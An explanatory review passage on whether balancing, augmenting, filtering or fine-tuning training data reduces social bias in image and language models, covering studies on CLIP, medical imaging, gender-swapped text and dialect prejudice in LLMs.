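Whether joint balancing works depends on how the data arose. Schrouff and colleagues show this with causal graphs and a simple task in which a network classifies handwritten digits as small or large. They added a strip of red or blue noise to the top of each image to represent a group attribute. In the unbalanced training data, 95% of the images with a red strip had the same label, so the network could use colour as a shortcut. In the test images, colour was unrelated to the label.

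| Training data | What produces each feature | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unbalanced | Label → digit; group → colour | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Balanced | Label → digit; group → colour | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Balanced, with a second factor | As above, and second factor → position of a cross | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Balanced, with a joint feature | Label → digit; label and group → colour | 0.67 | 0.00 |

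In the first two rows, the link between label and group is purely spurious. It comes from a hidden common cause, and each visible feature depends on either the label or the group but not both. Once balancing has broken the link, colour does not help the network predict the label. Schrouff and colleagues could no longer recover the colour from the network's internal features.

The third row corresponds to the children in the cooking photographs. Each image had a green cross at the top left or top right, and the cross's position was related to both the label and the group. The researchers balanced the label against colour only, so the network could still use the cross.

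In the last row, the strip was red only if the label and the group were both 0, and blue otherwise. If 0 stands for a small digit, no large digit had a red strip in training. In the test images, colour depended on the group alone, so some large digits had a red strip. A network that had learned "red means small" would get all of these wrong, which probably explains the zero. The overall accuracy of 0.67 fits this, since a network that failed on a quarter of the images and did well on the others would score about that.

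The zero depends on colour arising differently in the test than in training. But a joint feature can cause unequal treatment even if nothing changes after training. This example adapts a calculation by Schrouff and colleagues to hiring. A company has data on 100 men and 100 women, and half of each group is qualified. Earlier employers made every man a team manager at some point, but only the qualified women. So 150 people have management experience, and 100 of them are qualified. The best prediction from this feature gives people who have managed a team a two-thirds chance of being qualified, and everyone else a zero chance. The average score is then 2/3 for men and 1/3 for women, although the two groups are equally qualified.

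Joint balancing cannot correct this, because group and label are already independent and every weight is 1. The formula for balanced data shows why:

balanced data = P(features | label, group) × P(label) × P(group)

Balancing leaves the first term unchanged. That term describes what happens to a qualified woman or an unqualified man, including how employers treat them.

The joint feature is therefore a formal counterpart of entangled cultural structure. Management experience on a CV reflects both a person's ability and their society's treatment of men and women, and no part of the entry reflects ability alone. This only partly matches Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument. In a causal graph, the group is still a separate cause, whereas they argue that social practices help make up the category itself.

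Another remedy may work even when there is a joint feature. Schrouff and colleagues added a training penalty that discourages predictions from depending on the group among images with the same label. Worst-group accuracy improved markedly because the network could use the digit's shape instead. When the second factor was present, the same penalty worsened the results, apparently because it pushed the network to rely on the cross alone. A hiring model may have no feature as free of the group's influence as the digit's shape.

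Balancing can also create a link between group and features. This happens when the features cause the label, as when readers rate a review by its text. Suppose two groups of 100 reviews are equally well written, with 50 good and 50 poor texts in each. For reasons unrelated to the writing, readers mark all the good reviews and half the poor ones in group A as helpful, but only half the good ones and none of the poor ones in group B. Group A then has 75 helpful reviews and group B has 25. To bring both to 50, joint balancing gives group A's helpful reviews a weight of 2/3 and its unhelpful ones a weight of 2, and does the reverse in group B. In the weighted data, only a third of group A's reviews are well written, compared with two thirds of group B's.

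Schrouff and colleagues tested joint balancing on Amazon reviews, adding artificial spellings to mark the group. They compared a model trained on data balanced by both group and rating with one trained on data balanced by rating alone. On test data in which group and rating were unrelated, the jointly balanced model had much higher worst-group accuracy (0.40 against 0.09) and slightly higher overall accuracy (0.58 against 0.56). But the model balanced by rating alone reached 0.66 on data like its own training data, while the jointly balanced one reached only 0.57. Joint balancing therefore made the model fairer, but still less accurate than the text might allow.

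Ordinary photographs have no known causal graph. When Schrouff and colleagues balanced gender and blond hair in CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.67, still well below the overall accuracy of 0.84. They tried better initial training and the penalty to find out why, and concluded that the most likely cause was another hidden factor. No other single attribute stood out in the balanced data, so several small effects could be combining to cause the gap.

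### Balancing the training data of CLIP

The link that Girrbach and colleagues found between LAION-400M and models trained on such data was only a correlation. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of changing the data. They trained more than 150 CLIP models, each on one billion image–text pairs from a web collection called WebLI, and compared three versions of the data: the original, one that balanced perceived gender overall and within each occupation, and one that also balanced gender against likely proxies, such as "computer" and "briefcase", which a language model had suggested. They included proxies because a model might link pilots with men even in balanced data, since cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men elsewhere.

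Their algorithm chooses a probability q of keeping each pair, so that two averages over the whole collection are close to zero:

average of q × (s − π) ≈ 0

average of q × (s − π) × y ≈ 0

Here s is 1 if the pair shows a woman and 0 otherwise, π is the target share of women, and y is 1 if the pair involves a given occupation. The first condition brings the overall share of women to the target, which removes representation bias from the data. The second brings the share within the occupation to the same target, which removes association bias. The algorithm drops about 10% of the pairs instead of relying on weights, whose effect may fade.

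Alabdulmohsin and colleagues measured representation bias by calculating how much more probability a model gave to "man" than to "woman", on average, across 8,000 general photographs. They measured association bias by comparing how strongly the model linked each occupation with pictures of men and with pictures of women.

| | Representation bias | Association bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balancing gender and occupations | Fell | Fell |
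| Adding proxies | Fell further, especially in some larger models | Partly undid the improvement |
| Switching to balanced data late in training | Corrected it quickly | Corrected it only gradually |

Proxies probably hurt because they add conditions that the algorithm cannot all meet at once, so it meets the original ones less exactly. In the experiments on timing, the last tenth of training strongly affected representation bias, whichever version of the data came last. Association bias depended instead on how long a model had trained on balanced data in total, possibly because representation bias can amount to a general preference for one word, while association bias consists of many separate links. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore recommend using balanced data from the start.

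The models remained able to tell men from women. Balancing made them better at classifying images but worse at matching photographs with captions, because it had removed many image-caption pairs that showed people. In a further experiment with a newer type of model, SigLIP, and ten billion better-filtered examples, balancing slightly improved both classification and matching.

The SigLIP experiment also gives a rough measure of the remaining association bias. The researchers showed each model one picture of a man and one of a woman and asked which person had a certain job. On face photographs from FairFace, the gap between how often the model chose the man and the woman fell from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points for the most skewed occupation. This means the share of choices going to one gender fell from about 69% to about 65%.

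Alabdulmohsin and colleagues judge that balancing the data has an effect but is not enough to make a model behave fairly in later uses, and they advise combining it with changes to training or to the model's output. Their study covers only perceived gender and occupations, and software inferred both from the images and captions, so some of the remaining bias may come from errors in those labels.

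### Race information in medical images

A list of proxies can include only those someone has thought of. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found a case that experts had not anticipated. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images in which radiologists generally cannot see it. They then tested how well obvious explanations accounted for the results.

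| What the model used | Area under the ROC curve |
| --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays | 0.91 to 0.99 |
| Chest CT scans | 0.87 to 0.96 |
| Mammograms | 0.81 |
| Body-mass index only | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses only | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnosis and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |

The information about race was spread across the image. Networks could usually identify race almost as well from a ninth of an X-ray as from the whole. They still did well after the researchers removed the brightest areas, such as bone, or filtered the image until no anatomy was visible. A hospital that had not recorded race might balance its data by age, sex, diagnosis and body build instead, but these features contain only a small part of the information about race that a network can find in the image.

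Researchers have since identified some of the features that reveal race in medical images. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) reviews evidence that the mix of grey levels in a chest X-ray is enough to identify race, and that the position from which the X-ray is taken contributes a great deal. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted race less accurately from heart ultrasound and did not carry over well to another hospital. It attributes what success they had to known differences between the patient groups. Gichoya and colleagues' result may therefore not apply to every kind of scan.

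Balanced data can also still contain information about race. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) selected 844 Black and 844 white intensive-care patients, matched on age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. A model could still distinguish the groups from four vital signs, with an area under the curve of 0.74. The most useful vital sign was the reading from the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin and is affected in its accuracy by skin colour. With heart rate, breathing rate and the oximeter's readings, the area was 0.72. When they replaced the oximeter's readings with oxygen measured directly in an artery, it fell to 0.60. The data contained a measurement error that differed by group, and including equal numbers of patients from each group cannot correct such an error.

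*Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study so far, covering 1.3 million microscope slides of tissue from 257,322 patients. Its network predicted race with an average area under the curve of 0.662 across 25 organs. Training on equal numbers from each racial group lowered this only to 0.644, so unequal group sizes explain little of the network's ability to predict race. In skin, the network could still predict race, with an area of 0.728, when the training groups also had similar diagnoses.

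Chen and colleagues point out that none of this proves that a diagnostic model uses the information, though some evidence suggests that it can matter. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) used LEACE to erase linear information about age, sex and race from chest X-ray embeddings, and age groups then differed less in how often models called sick patients healthy. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), which uses 702,206 images from ten public datasets, traces gaps between groups to another cause, one decision threshold for everyone. A developer could change that without changing the training data.

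Balancing group and disease together is still worthwhile when a developer knows both. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* describes networks that diagnosed artery disease from calf scans made with a combination of light and sound. The networks did significantly worse when the disease was more common in one sex than the other in their training data, and joint balancing removes that difference in prevalence. Finding unknown shortcuts is harder. *ShortKit-ML* combines 13 methods of detecting them in medical-image embeddings because no single method is reliable everywhere, and three of the 13 gave a false positive every time on test data that contained no shortcut.

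## Experiments with curated and filtered text

Developers balance photograph collections mostly by choosing which photographs to keep. When they balance text, they can also rewrite the examples, as in counterfactual augmentation, which changes one sentence at a time.

### What a swap changes and what it leaves in place

Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, tried swapping gendered words in 50 million tokens (words or parts of words) of ordinary news, web pages and Wikipedia. One news sentence begins "jackson had a message for his friend on monday". Jackson then calls the friend "brother" and urges him to turn himself in because he has already hurt people. The program changed "his" to "her" and "brother" to "sister" but left the name Jackson, the violence, the appeal to surrender and the tone unchanged. A model can therefore still learn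 from other sentences that such names and topics go with men. If Jackson is a real man, the new sentence is also false.

Swaps of age and religion go wrong more often than swaps of gender. A speaker who missed his fans, "especially the kids", now missed "the over-70s". The program turned a Lutheran credit union into a "satsangi" one. It also changed a Catholic school, which had fired a teacher after her mother's obituary named the teacher's female partner, into a "muni" school. A language model made the school Hindu instead, which reads better but is just as untrue. Görge and colleagues point out that writers use "he" and "she" in sentences about anything, but mention age or religion mainly when it matters to the subject. These failures illustrate the philosophical objection that a social category cannot change while everything around it stays fixed.

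Görge and colleagues compared simple swapping with a more careful version. The careful program skips sentences that contain a year or a word such as "president", "war" or "election", because swapping there could falsify history. It works out how many swaps the corpus needs, usually lets a language model pick the new word, and asks a language model to check the result. They measured imbalance as follows:

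imbalance = ½ × Σ |group's share of mentions − 1/number of groups|

The corpus had 592,243 words for men and 235,461 for women, or 71.6% and 28.4%, which gives an imbalance of 0.216.

| | Sentences changed | Imbalance before | Imbalance after | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender, simple | 190,000 | 0.216 | 0.121 | 40% |
| Gender, careful | 80,000 | 0.216 | 0.080 | 77% |
| Age, simple | 18,000 | 0.355 | 0.054 | 23% |
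| Age, careful | 1,300 | 0.355 | 0.334 | 78% |
| Religion, simple | 6,100 | 0.409 | 0.217 | 6% |
| Religion, careful | 1,200 | 0.409 | 0.378 | 46% |

The last column is rough, because one person judged 100 sentences per method. Leaving a sentence unchanged counted as correct if it had no good swap. Even so, for age and religion, the careful program clearly made far fewer mistakes but barely changed the imbalance.

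The imbalance score also doesn't show which gender's words are more common. The simple program only turned men's words into women's, in 190,000 sentences, so the remaining score of 0.121 probably means that women's words had become the majority, at about 62%. The careful program never changes sentences about presidents and wars, so any link between men and political power in those sentences remains.

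### Fine-tuning on cleaned text

Görge and colleagues also removed 13,452 strongly stereotyped sentences about men or women. They then fine-tuned three language models, with 0.6, 1 and 8 billion parameters, on the resulting text. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller collection of text. Many earlier studies had compared a model fine-tuned on altered text only with the original model. Görge and colleagues added a model fine-tuned on unaltered text, which shows the effect of fine-tuning alone.

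The table gives results on two benchmarks. A score of 50 is neutral on CrowS-Pairs, and 0 is neutral on BBQ. BBQ measures how far the model's guesses follow stereotypes when the accompanying text does not answer the question.

| | Original model | Fine-tuned on unaltered text | Fine-tuned on carefully swapped text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CrowS-Pairs, Qwen3 0.6B | 52.5 | 51.3 | 53.8 |
| CrowS-Pairs, Llama 3.2 1B | 63.8 | 64.4 | 61.6 |
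| CrowS-Pairs, Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1 | 60.3 | 62.5 |
| BBQ, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| BBQ, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.112 | 0.065 | 0.050 |
| BBQ, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.112 | 0.016 | 0.077 |

Fine-tuning on cleaned text cut the largest model's BBQ score by about a third, but fine-tuning on unaltered text cut it by 86%, so the drop can't be credited to the cleaning. In the 1-billion-parameter model, cleaned text did slightly better than unaltered text on both benchmarks, but differences this small could be chance. Fine-tuning also lowered both Llama models' scores on a test of common sense, by about three points for the smaller and five to six for the larger, with or without the swaps.

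In a simpler test, which gave a clearer result, the models completed each of 20 phrases, such as "The nurse is a" and "The engineer is a", 100 times. The figures below, converted from Görge and colleagues' scores, are the share of gendered completions that were female, first for ten stereotypically female jobs and then for ten stereotypically male ones.

| | Original model | Unaltered text | Carefully swapped text |
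| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 78% / 36% | 85% / 29% | 95% / 65% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 73% / 25% | 72% / 19% | 87% / 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% / 21% | 60% / 20% | 74% / 47% |

Görge and colleagues describe this as success on the male jobs and over-correction on the female ones. The figures can also be read more favourably. In all three models, the gap between the two kinds of job, which is the association bias, was smaller after training on swapped text than after training on unaltered text. In the largest model it was 27 points instead of 40. On this reading, the problem is that every job moved towards women.

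One-way swapping would produce this pattern. Suppose nine in ten sentences about nurses use "she" and nine in ten about engineers use "he". Changing half of the "he"s to "she" would raise the share of "she" from 90% to 95% for nurses and from 10% to 55% for engineers. Swapping half of the pronouns in each direction would bring both shares to 50%.

Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025) report a much larger improvement in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*. They continued BERT's training on gender-balanced text, and its "he"–"she" bias score fell from 1.27 to 0.08 with no loss on other tasks. The score is based on the probabilities the model gives to gendered words in sentences about jobs. Gender swapping equalises almost exactly those probabilities, so the result is weaker evidence about bias in names, topics and tone.

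### Augmentation from the start of training

Görge and colleagues suspect that their 18.7 million tokens of fine-tuning text were too few to override what the models had already learned. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery avoided this problem in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) by training small models from scratch. Their corpus has about 100 million words, including children's books, subtitles and speech to children, whereas Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. One training run takes about 30 GPU-hours, compared with more than 500 for BERT.

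Adding a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered word made the corpus 59% larger. The bias score was the average of CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet scores, and the performance score was the average of tests of grammar and basic world knowledge. Adding the swapped sentences clearly lowered the bias score. The model learned some aspects of language more slowly, but by the end of training it performed nearly as well as the ordinary model. Runs with four different random starting points gave similar results.

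Better language models tend to have higher bias scores. Across 16 standard models, Trhlik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between performance and bias score. To check that the lower bias score was not just a sign of a weaker model, they trained another model on a corpus that duplicated the same number of randomly chosen sentences. Its performance fell just as much, but its bias score fell only a little. Balance therefore accounts for most of the reduction in bias, while the loss in performance seems to come from repetition. This is the best evidence that augmentation works, although it rests on two benchmarks with known faults and includes no test of a finished application.

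Perturbation augmentation rewrites text more thoroughly. A language model randomly changes the gender or race of people in the corpus, adjusting names as well as pronouns. In one passage, it changed "Catherine" to "Cameron". Bias fell further than with swapped copies, and performance rose slightly. Trhlik and colleagues think the greater variety of wording may explain this.

Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, also attribute the harm from plain swaps of gendered words to poor wording. Swapped sentences differ from the text a model was first trained on, so fine-tuning on them makes its language less natural. They use a larger model to rewrite each swapped sentence with more context, then discard the most ambiguous sentences, as measured with the smaller model (for example, the worst 30%). In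 their tests this reduced bias without making the models less fluent. The larger model may, however, introduce its own biases into the text.

### Whether bias carries over to the final task

Many developers take a model that someone else has pretrained on general text and fine-tune it for one task. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) asked whether reducing bias in the pretrained model makes the final system fairer. They found that it may not help, and that curating the fine-tuning data is more promising. Pretraining still mattered, though, because simply changing how often words occur together in the fine-tuning data had no effect when the model had been pretrained.

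Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, ran similar experiments with BERT. In one task, the model guesses people's occupations from their biographies. Adding random noise to BERT's embeddings before fine-tuning barely changed the bias in its guesses. They then fitted this equation across occupations:

log(TPR for "she" / TPR for "he") = β₀ + β₁ × pretrained bias + β₂ × share of "she" biographies

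TPR is the true positive rate, here the share of an occupation's members whom the model classifies correctly. The pretrained bias is how strongly BERT links the occupation with "she" before fine-tuning. The coefficient on the fine-tuning data, β₂, was larger than β₁. That supports Steed and colleagues, though the two coefficients are not directly comparable because their variables have different units.

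Baksi and colleagues next dropped biographies until each occupation had as many with "she" as with "he". The bias stayed the same. (Their abstract suggests that small changes of this kind have a large effect, but the experiment they describe shows the reverse.) Then they searched BERT's embeddings for words close to "he" or "she" and deleted the top 75 from the biographies. This removed proxies for gender that had remained after the counts were balanced, and it reduced the bias in every occupation.

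Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) report the opposing result in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned a model twice, correcting for bias only in the first round and using new examples in the second. For hate speech detection, the correction penalized the model for relying on words such as "Muslim", measured by how much the prediction changes when the word is missing. The table shows how often the final model wrongly flagged harmless *New York Times* sentences that mention a social group.

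| | Harmless sentences flagged |
| --- | --- |
| One round, no correction | 31% |
| Two rounds, no correction | 25% |
| Two rounds, correction in the first only | 19% |
| One round, with correction | 16% |

Some of the benefit remained after the second round, but the first figure varied greatly between runs. On the hate speech collection itself, the measure of excess false positives for sentences about these groups fell only slightly, from 37.4 to 34.3, whereas correcting the model during its final training lowered it to 18.7. Jin and colleagues also found that the effect could transfer to different tasks, though less reliably when one model had to address several kinds of bias.

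The two sets of results are compatible because Jin and colleagues corrected the model while it was learning a labelled task, often one close to its final use, whereas Steed and colleagues changed a general model before it had learned any task. A developer who can correct the final training has little reason to rely on either earlier correction.

More recent work on images supports the findings of Steed and colleagues. *From Global to Local* (2025) found no dependable link between bias in pretrained CLIP models and bias in their later uses, and offers an explanation: different CLIP models end up with the same internal representation when developers adapt them to the same language model. However, *Bias after Prompting* (2025) points out that most research on language models has concerned fine-tuned systems of BERT's type. Many people now adapt a model just by writing instructions for it, which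 leaves its parameters unchanged, so no later training can overwrite what it learned from its original corpus.

### Side effects of filtering

Filters can harm the groups they are supposed to protect. Dodge and colleagues (2021) found that blocklists had removed text by and about minorities from a large web corpus. Xu and colleagues (2021) found that detoxifying language models made them worse at handling minority dialects. Gururangan and colleagues (2022) found that filters meant to select high-quality writing favoured text from wealthier places.

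These results and filters are old, but the mechanism is general. A blocklist cannot tell whether a word is being used as an insult or as a description of oneself. Classifiers make similar mistakes. Jin and colleagues cite 2019 research in which hate speech classifiers wrongly flagged text in African American English more often than other text. Baksi and colleagues' fine-tuned BERT classified the single word "gay" as toxic. Removing every mention of such words from the fine-tuning data did not fix this, apparently because BERT had already learned the association from the web. A corpus filtered by such a model would lose ordinary writing by and about gay people.

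Newer research pipelines filter sentences rather than whole pages. Görge and colleagues use one language model to find possible stereotypes and a larger one to analyse the wording, such as whether a sentence is about one person or a whole group. A formula turns this analysis into a score from 0 to 1, and they remove sentences that score above about 0.63. The filter removed 15,645 (2.8%) of 555,767 sentences that mention gender, age or religion.

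This removes far less text than a blocklist, but it still makes the same kind of error. The sentence "he's a muslim somali immigrant" scored 0.72, and one in which a woman criticises "racist, sexist, homophobic" people scored 0.99. On a sample of sentences about age, precision (the share of removals that were right) was only 62% and recall (the share of stereotypes caught) only 64.5%, each averaged with the equivalent figure for harmless sentences. Görge and colleagues accept these errors for now because they think removing too many sentences should not get in the way of reducing bias. They did not measure whether the errors fall mainly on minorities, which matters more than the total number of errors.

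An alternative is to rewrite offensive text. Trhlik and colleagues' software labelled 3.4% of the sentences in their corpus as toxic or hateful, and a check of 200 confirmed that most were. They tried two remedies:

- **Rewriting** the sentences with a large language model slightly improved performance but reduced bias surprisingly little, perhaps because the large model's own biases came with its wording.
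- **Deleting** the sentences reduced bias significantly and slightly harmed performance. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance equally but did not reduce bias as much.

The second result is good evidence that toxic text contributes to stereotyped associations. It does not settle the older worry about minority dialects, because neither bias benchmark tests how well a model handles them. Deleting toxic text can also make a model less useful for moderation. Görge and colleagues describe a study in which filtering made 1.5-billion-parameter models produce less toxic text but also made them worse at recognising it.

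### What a balanced corpus should match

Every method of balancing needs a target, and researchers often adopt one without defending it. Görge and colleagues aim for equal shares, while noting that some uses may call for shares that match the population. The difference can be enormous. Their corpus has 27,469 mentions of five religions:

| | Mentions in the corpus | Mentions if all five were equal |
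| --- | --- | --- |
| Christianity | 16,725 | 5,494 |
| Islam | 5,416 | 5,494 |
| Judaism | 4,227 | 5,494 |
| Hinduism | 724 | 5,494 |
| Buddhism | 377 | 5,494 |

Giving each religion an equal share of mentions would require about fifteen times as many mentions of Buddhism. Matching shares to the world's population would cut mentions of Judaism from 4,227 to fewer than 100, because Jews are about 0.2% of the world's people, and most of the corpus's material on Jewish history and thought would disappear. Neither target reflects how much there is to say about a religion in English.

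Perturbation augmentation sets an unusual target for how often each demographic group appears. Of the passages in Trhlik and colleagues' rewritten corpus, 27.9% had a person changed to non-binary, 26.8% to a woman and 24.2% to a man. Changes of race were divided almost equally among six groups, so people were changed to Pacific Islander about as often as to white. These proportions match neither the population nor current practice, but they may still be sensible if the aim is to stop a model from inferring people's gender or race from context, since equal numbers leave no pattern to infer them from.

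For occupations, a third candidate is the current real-world shares. These suit a tool that answers questions about the labour market, but an ideal such as equal shares is more useful for a tool that drafts job advertisements. A general-purpose model has to do both jobs, and no single share in its training text suits both. It would need to learn the current shares and also when to ignore them, and balancing cannot teach it both.

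### Why the effect of a change is hard to predict

Even a developer who has chosen a target for a model's outputs does not know what training data will achieve it. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, consider an image generator that should show women in each profession at the rate given in official labour statistics. Several studies they cite found that matching those rates in the training data is not enough, and no known training method produces the desired result. Models can exaggerate an imbalance in their data by amounts that vary from case to case.

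Biderman and colleagues contrast this with scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's average loss quite accurately from its size and the computing power used to train it. No comparable formula exists for bias. Average loss measures performance across all text, whereas a particular bias depends on a small part of the text, what else the model has learned and every later stage of training. Researchers also tend to measure bias only in finished models, so they rarely see when it arises.

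Studies that have examined when bias appears during training have found different timings. *Fairness Dynamics During Training* (Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) followed a language model with 6.9 billion parameters. Its answers about men and women in various jobs were about equally good until roughly step 80,000, after which it became more accurate and confident when the right answer was "male". Stopping training at that point would have cut the gap in their fairness measure from 0.73 to 0.05 and lowered accuracy on a word-prediction test by 1.7%. In Trhlik and colleagues' small model, bias appeared early, before most of the improvement in language.

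Trhlik and colleagues propose using small models to test the effects of changes to a corpus with less compute. They applied several existing corrections to BERT and to their own model, and the resulting shifts in bias and performance had a correlation of 0.98 between the two models. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because it comes from about eight corrections and the statistical method picks the combination of bias and performance that makes the two models agree best. BERT is also tiny by current standards. Trhlik and colleagues recommend small models only for finding promising methods, which developers should then test at full size.

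## Experiments on language models trained to avoid biased answers

After pretraining, a language model can continue a text but is not yet a useful assistant. Companies therefore train it further to answer questions helpfully and without open prejudice. This training changes the model's behaviour directly and leaves the original corpus unchanged.

### What training on human feedback changes

Developers usually start with examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices and gives every new answer a score, called a reward. Training shifts the chat model towards answers with high rewards, usually with a penalty for moving far from its earlier probabilities. If this works perfectly, the result is:

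new probability of an answer = original probability × e^(reward/β) / Z

Here β is the strength of the penalty, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1.

Suppose a user asks whether one ethnic group is more dangerous than another, and the pretrained model would answer "yes" half the time. If the reward for "yes" is two points lower than for "no" and β is 0.5, training divides the odds of "yes" by e⁴, or about 55, and the model gives that answer less than 2% of the time. If a user instead asks whether Ben or Julia should lead a management workshop, the pretrained model might choose Ben 70% of the time. Both answers are polite, so people have no reason to prefer one, and the rewards are equal. The reward term cancels out, and the model still chooses Ben 70% of the time.

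Real training is more complicated than the formula because the same parameters produce every answer, so a change made for one question can affect others. The formula explains why an association could persist after training, but experiments are needed to test whether it does.

Researchers usually describe a model's bias as explicit or implicit, but "open" and "indirect" are safer terms because nobody has shown that a model has an unconscious mind. The standard for both is that people who differ only in a group attribute should get the same treatment. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025) describes a model that rejects the idea that men are better leaders but still favours male candidates for leadership posts. Indirect bias can also appear in writing style. The paper quotes a pair of reference letters in which a model praised Kelly's interpersonal skills and called Joseph a natural leader.

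Training after pretraining seems to reduce some open bias. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, gave 77 models the beginnings of sentences to complete, such as "We are". Nearly all the models that had only been pretrained produced text that favoured the speaker's group and disparaged others, but only some of the models with further training did.

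### Judgements based on dialect

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested what language models infer about a writer when nobody mentions race. They adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in two dialects. They gave the models a text in African American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", or the same text with "I am" instead of "I be", and had them complete a sentence about the kind of person who would say this.

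One set of texts consisted of 2,019 tweets and their translations into Standard American English. Because each pair had the same meaning, any difference in the results had to come from the wording. Another set contained unrelated tweets in the two dialects. This is more realistic because people who speak differently often write about different things, but it means the topic could also affect the results.

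Across 12 language models from the GPT-2 to the GPT-4 generation, the adjectives most closely linked to African American English included "lazy", "stupid" and "dirty". These adjectives were closer to the stereotypes of African Americans that psychologists recorded in 1933 than to those recorded in 2012. When the researchers asked the models openly about African Americans, the answers were much more positive.

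The models also linked African American English with less prestigious jobs. They associated it most with occupations such as cook, soldier and guard, and least with ones that require a degree, such as professor, psychologist and economist. The association accounted for about 19% of the variation in prestige between occupations. In two imaginary trials, the only evidence about the defendant was the defendant's text.

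| Models' decision | African American English | Standard American English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convict a person accused of an unspecified crime | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Sentence a convicted murderer to death | 27.7% | 22.8% |

These percentages combine the translated and the unrelated tweets, so differences in topic may explain part of the gaps, although Hofmann and colleagues report that the two sets gave consistent results overall. Because a real court would have more evidence than one tweet, the trials are better evidence that dialect can change a decision than of how large the change would be in a real case.

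Neither a general bias against dialects nor one against non-standard writing could adequately explain the results. The researchers tested both explanations with texts in other dialects, including Appalachian English, and texts with errors added.

GPT-3 was not trained on human feedback, but its successor GPT-3.5 was. A comparison of the two supports the idea that such training mainly reduces open bias. The table shows how favourable the models' strongest associations were, on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

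| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asked openly about African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Given only a text in the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The open associations improved clearly, while the change in the associations with the dialect was not statistically significant. Hofmann and colleagues say that human feedback makes the discrepancy worse. The gap between the two rows did widen, but because the open answers improved, not because prejudice against the dialect grew. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may also differ in ways other than human feedback.

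Larger models were better at processing African American English but showed more prejudice against its speakers. The researchers argue that people easily recognise open racism, so filters and human raters remove much of it, but common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. Similarly, equal rewards in the workshop example leave the original association unchanged.

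GPT-4 is now several generations old, but newer research has extended the method. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes a study by Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji of ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Abdullah and Orji wrote 260 sets of sentences, each set expressing the same meaning in Standard American English, African American Vernacular English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. The models judged each writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, which produced more than half a million scores for adjectives such as "reliable" and "shady".

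The models associated the dialects with different stereotypes. The Nigerian varieties matter because comparing two American dialects cannot show whether a model reacts to a writer's race or to the dialect's low prestige. A model that reacted only to prestige should treat Nigerian Standard English, the language of schools and newspapers, much better than Nigerian Pidgin. Orji argues that any difference in how a model responds to versions of a sentence must come from the dialect, since the meaning is the same. But the translations must also match in tone, which is hard to guarantee when one version sounds like a chat between friends and another like a letter. The study also measured associations with adjectives, which may or may not affect decisions made with a landlord's software.

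### Word associations and choices between people

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, looked for indirect bias without using dialect. GPT-4 appeared almost unbiased on standard benchmarks. On 98% of BBQ's ambiguous questions, for example, it correctly chose the answer that there was not enough information.

They then adapted the Implicit Association Test for chat models. The model receives a shuffled list of words and must write one of two group labels, such as "boy" or "girl", next to each. The score is:

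score = share of the first label's words that fit its stereotype + share of the second label's words that fit its stereotype − 1

A score of 0 means the choices showed no overall stereotype, and a score of 1 means every choice followed the stereotype. In one answer, GPT-4 assigned "girl" to seven school subjects, five of them in the arts and humanities, and "boy" to seven others, five of them in science and mathematics. That answer scores 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. Another answer, which paired "white" with all eight pleasant words and "black" with all eight unpleasant ones, scores 1.

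The study covered eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. On average, the models showed bias on 19 of the 21. Larger models tended to have higher bias scores.

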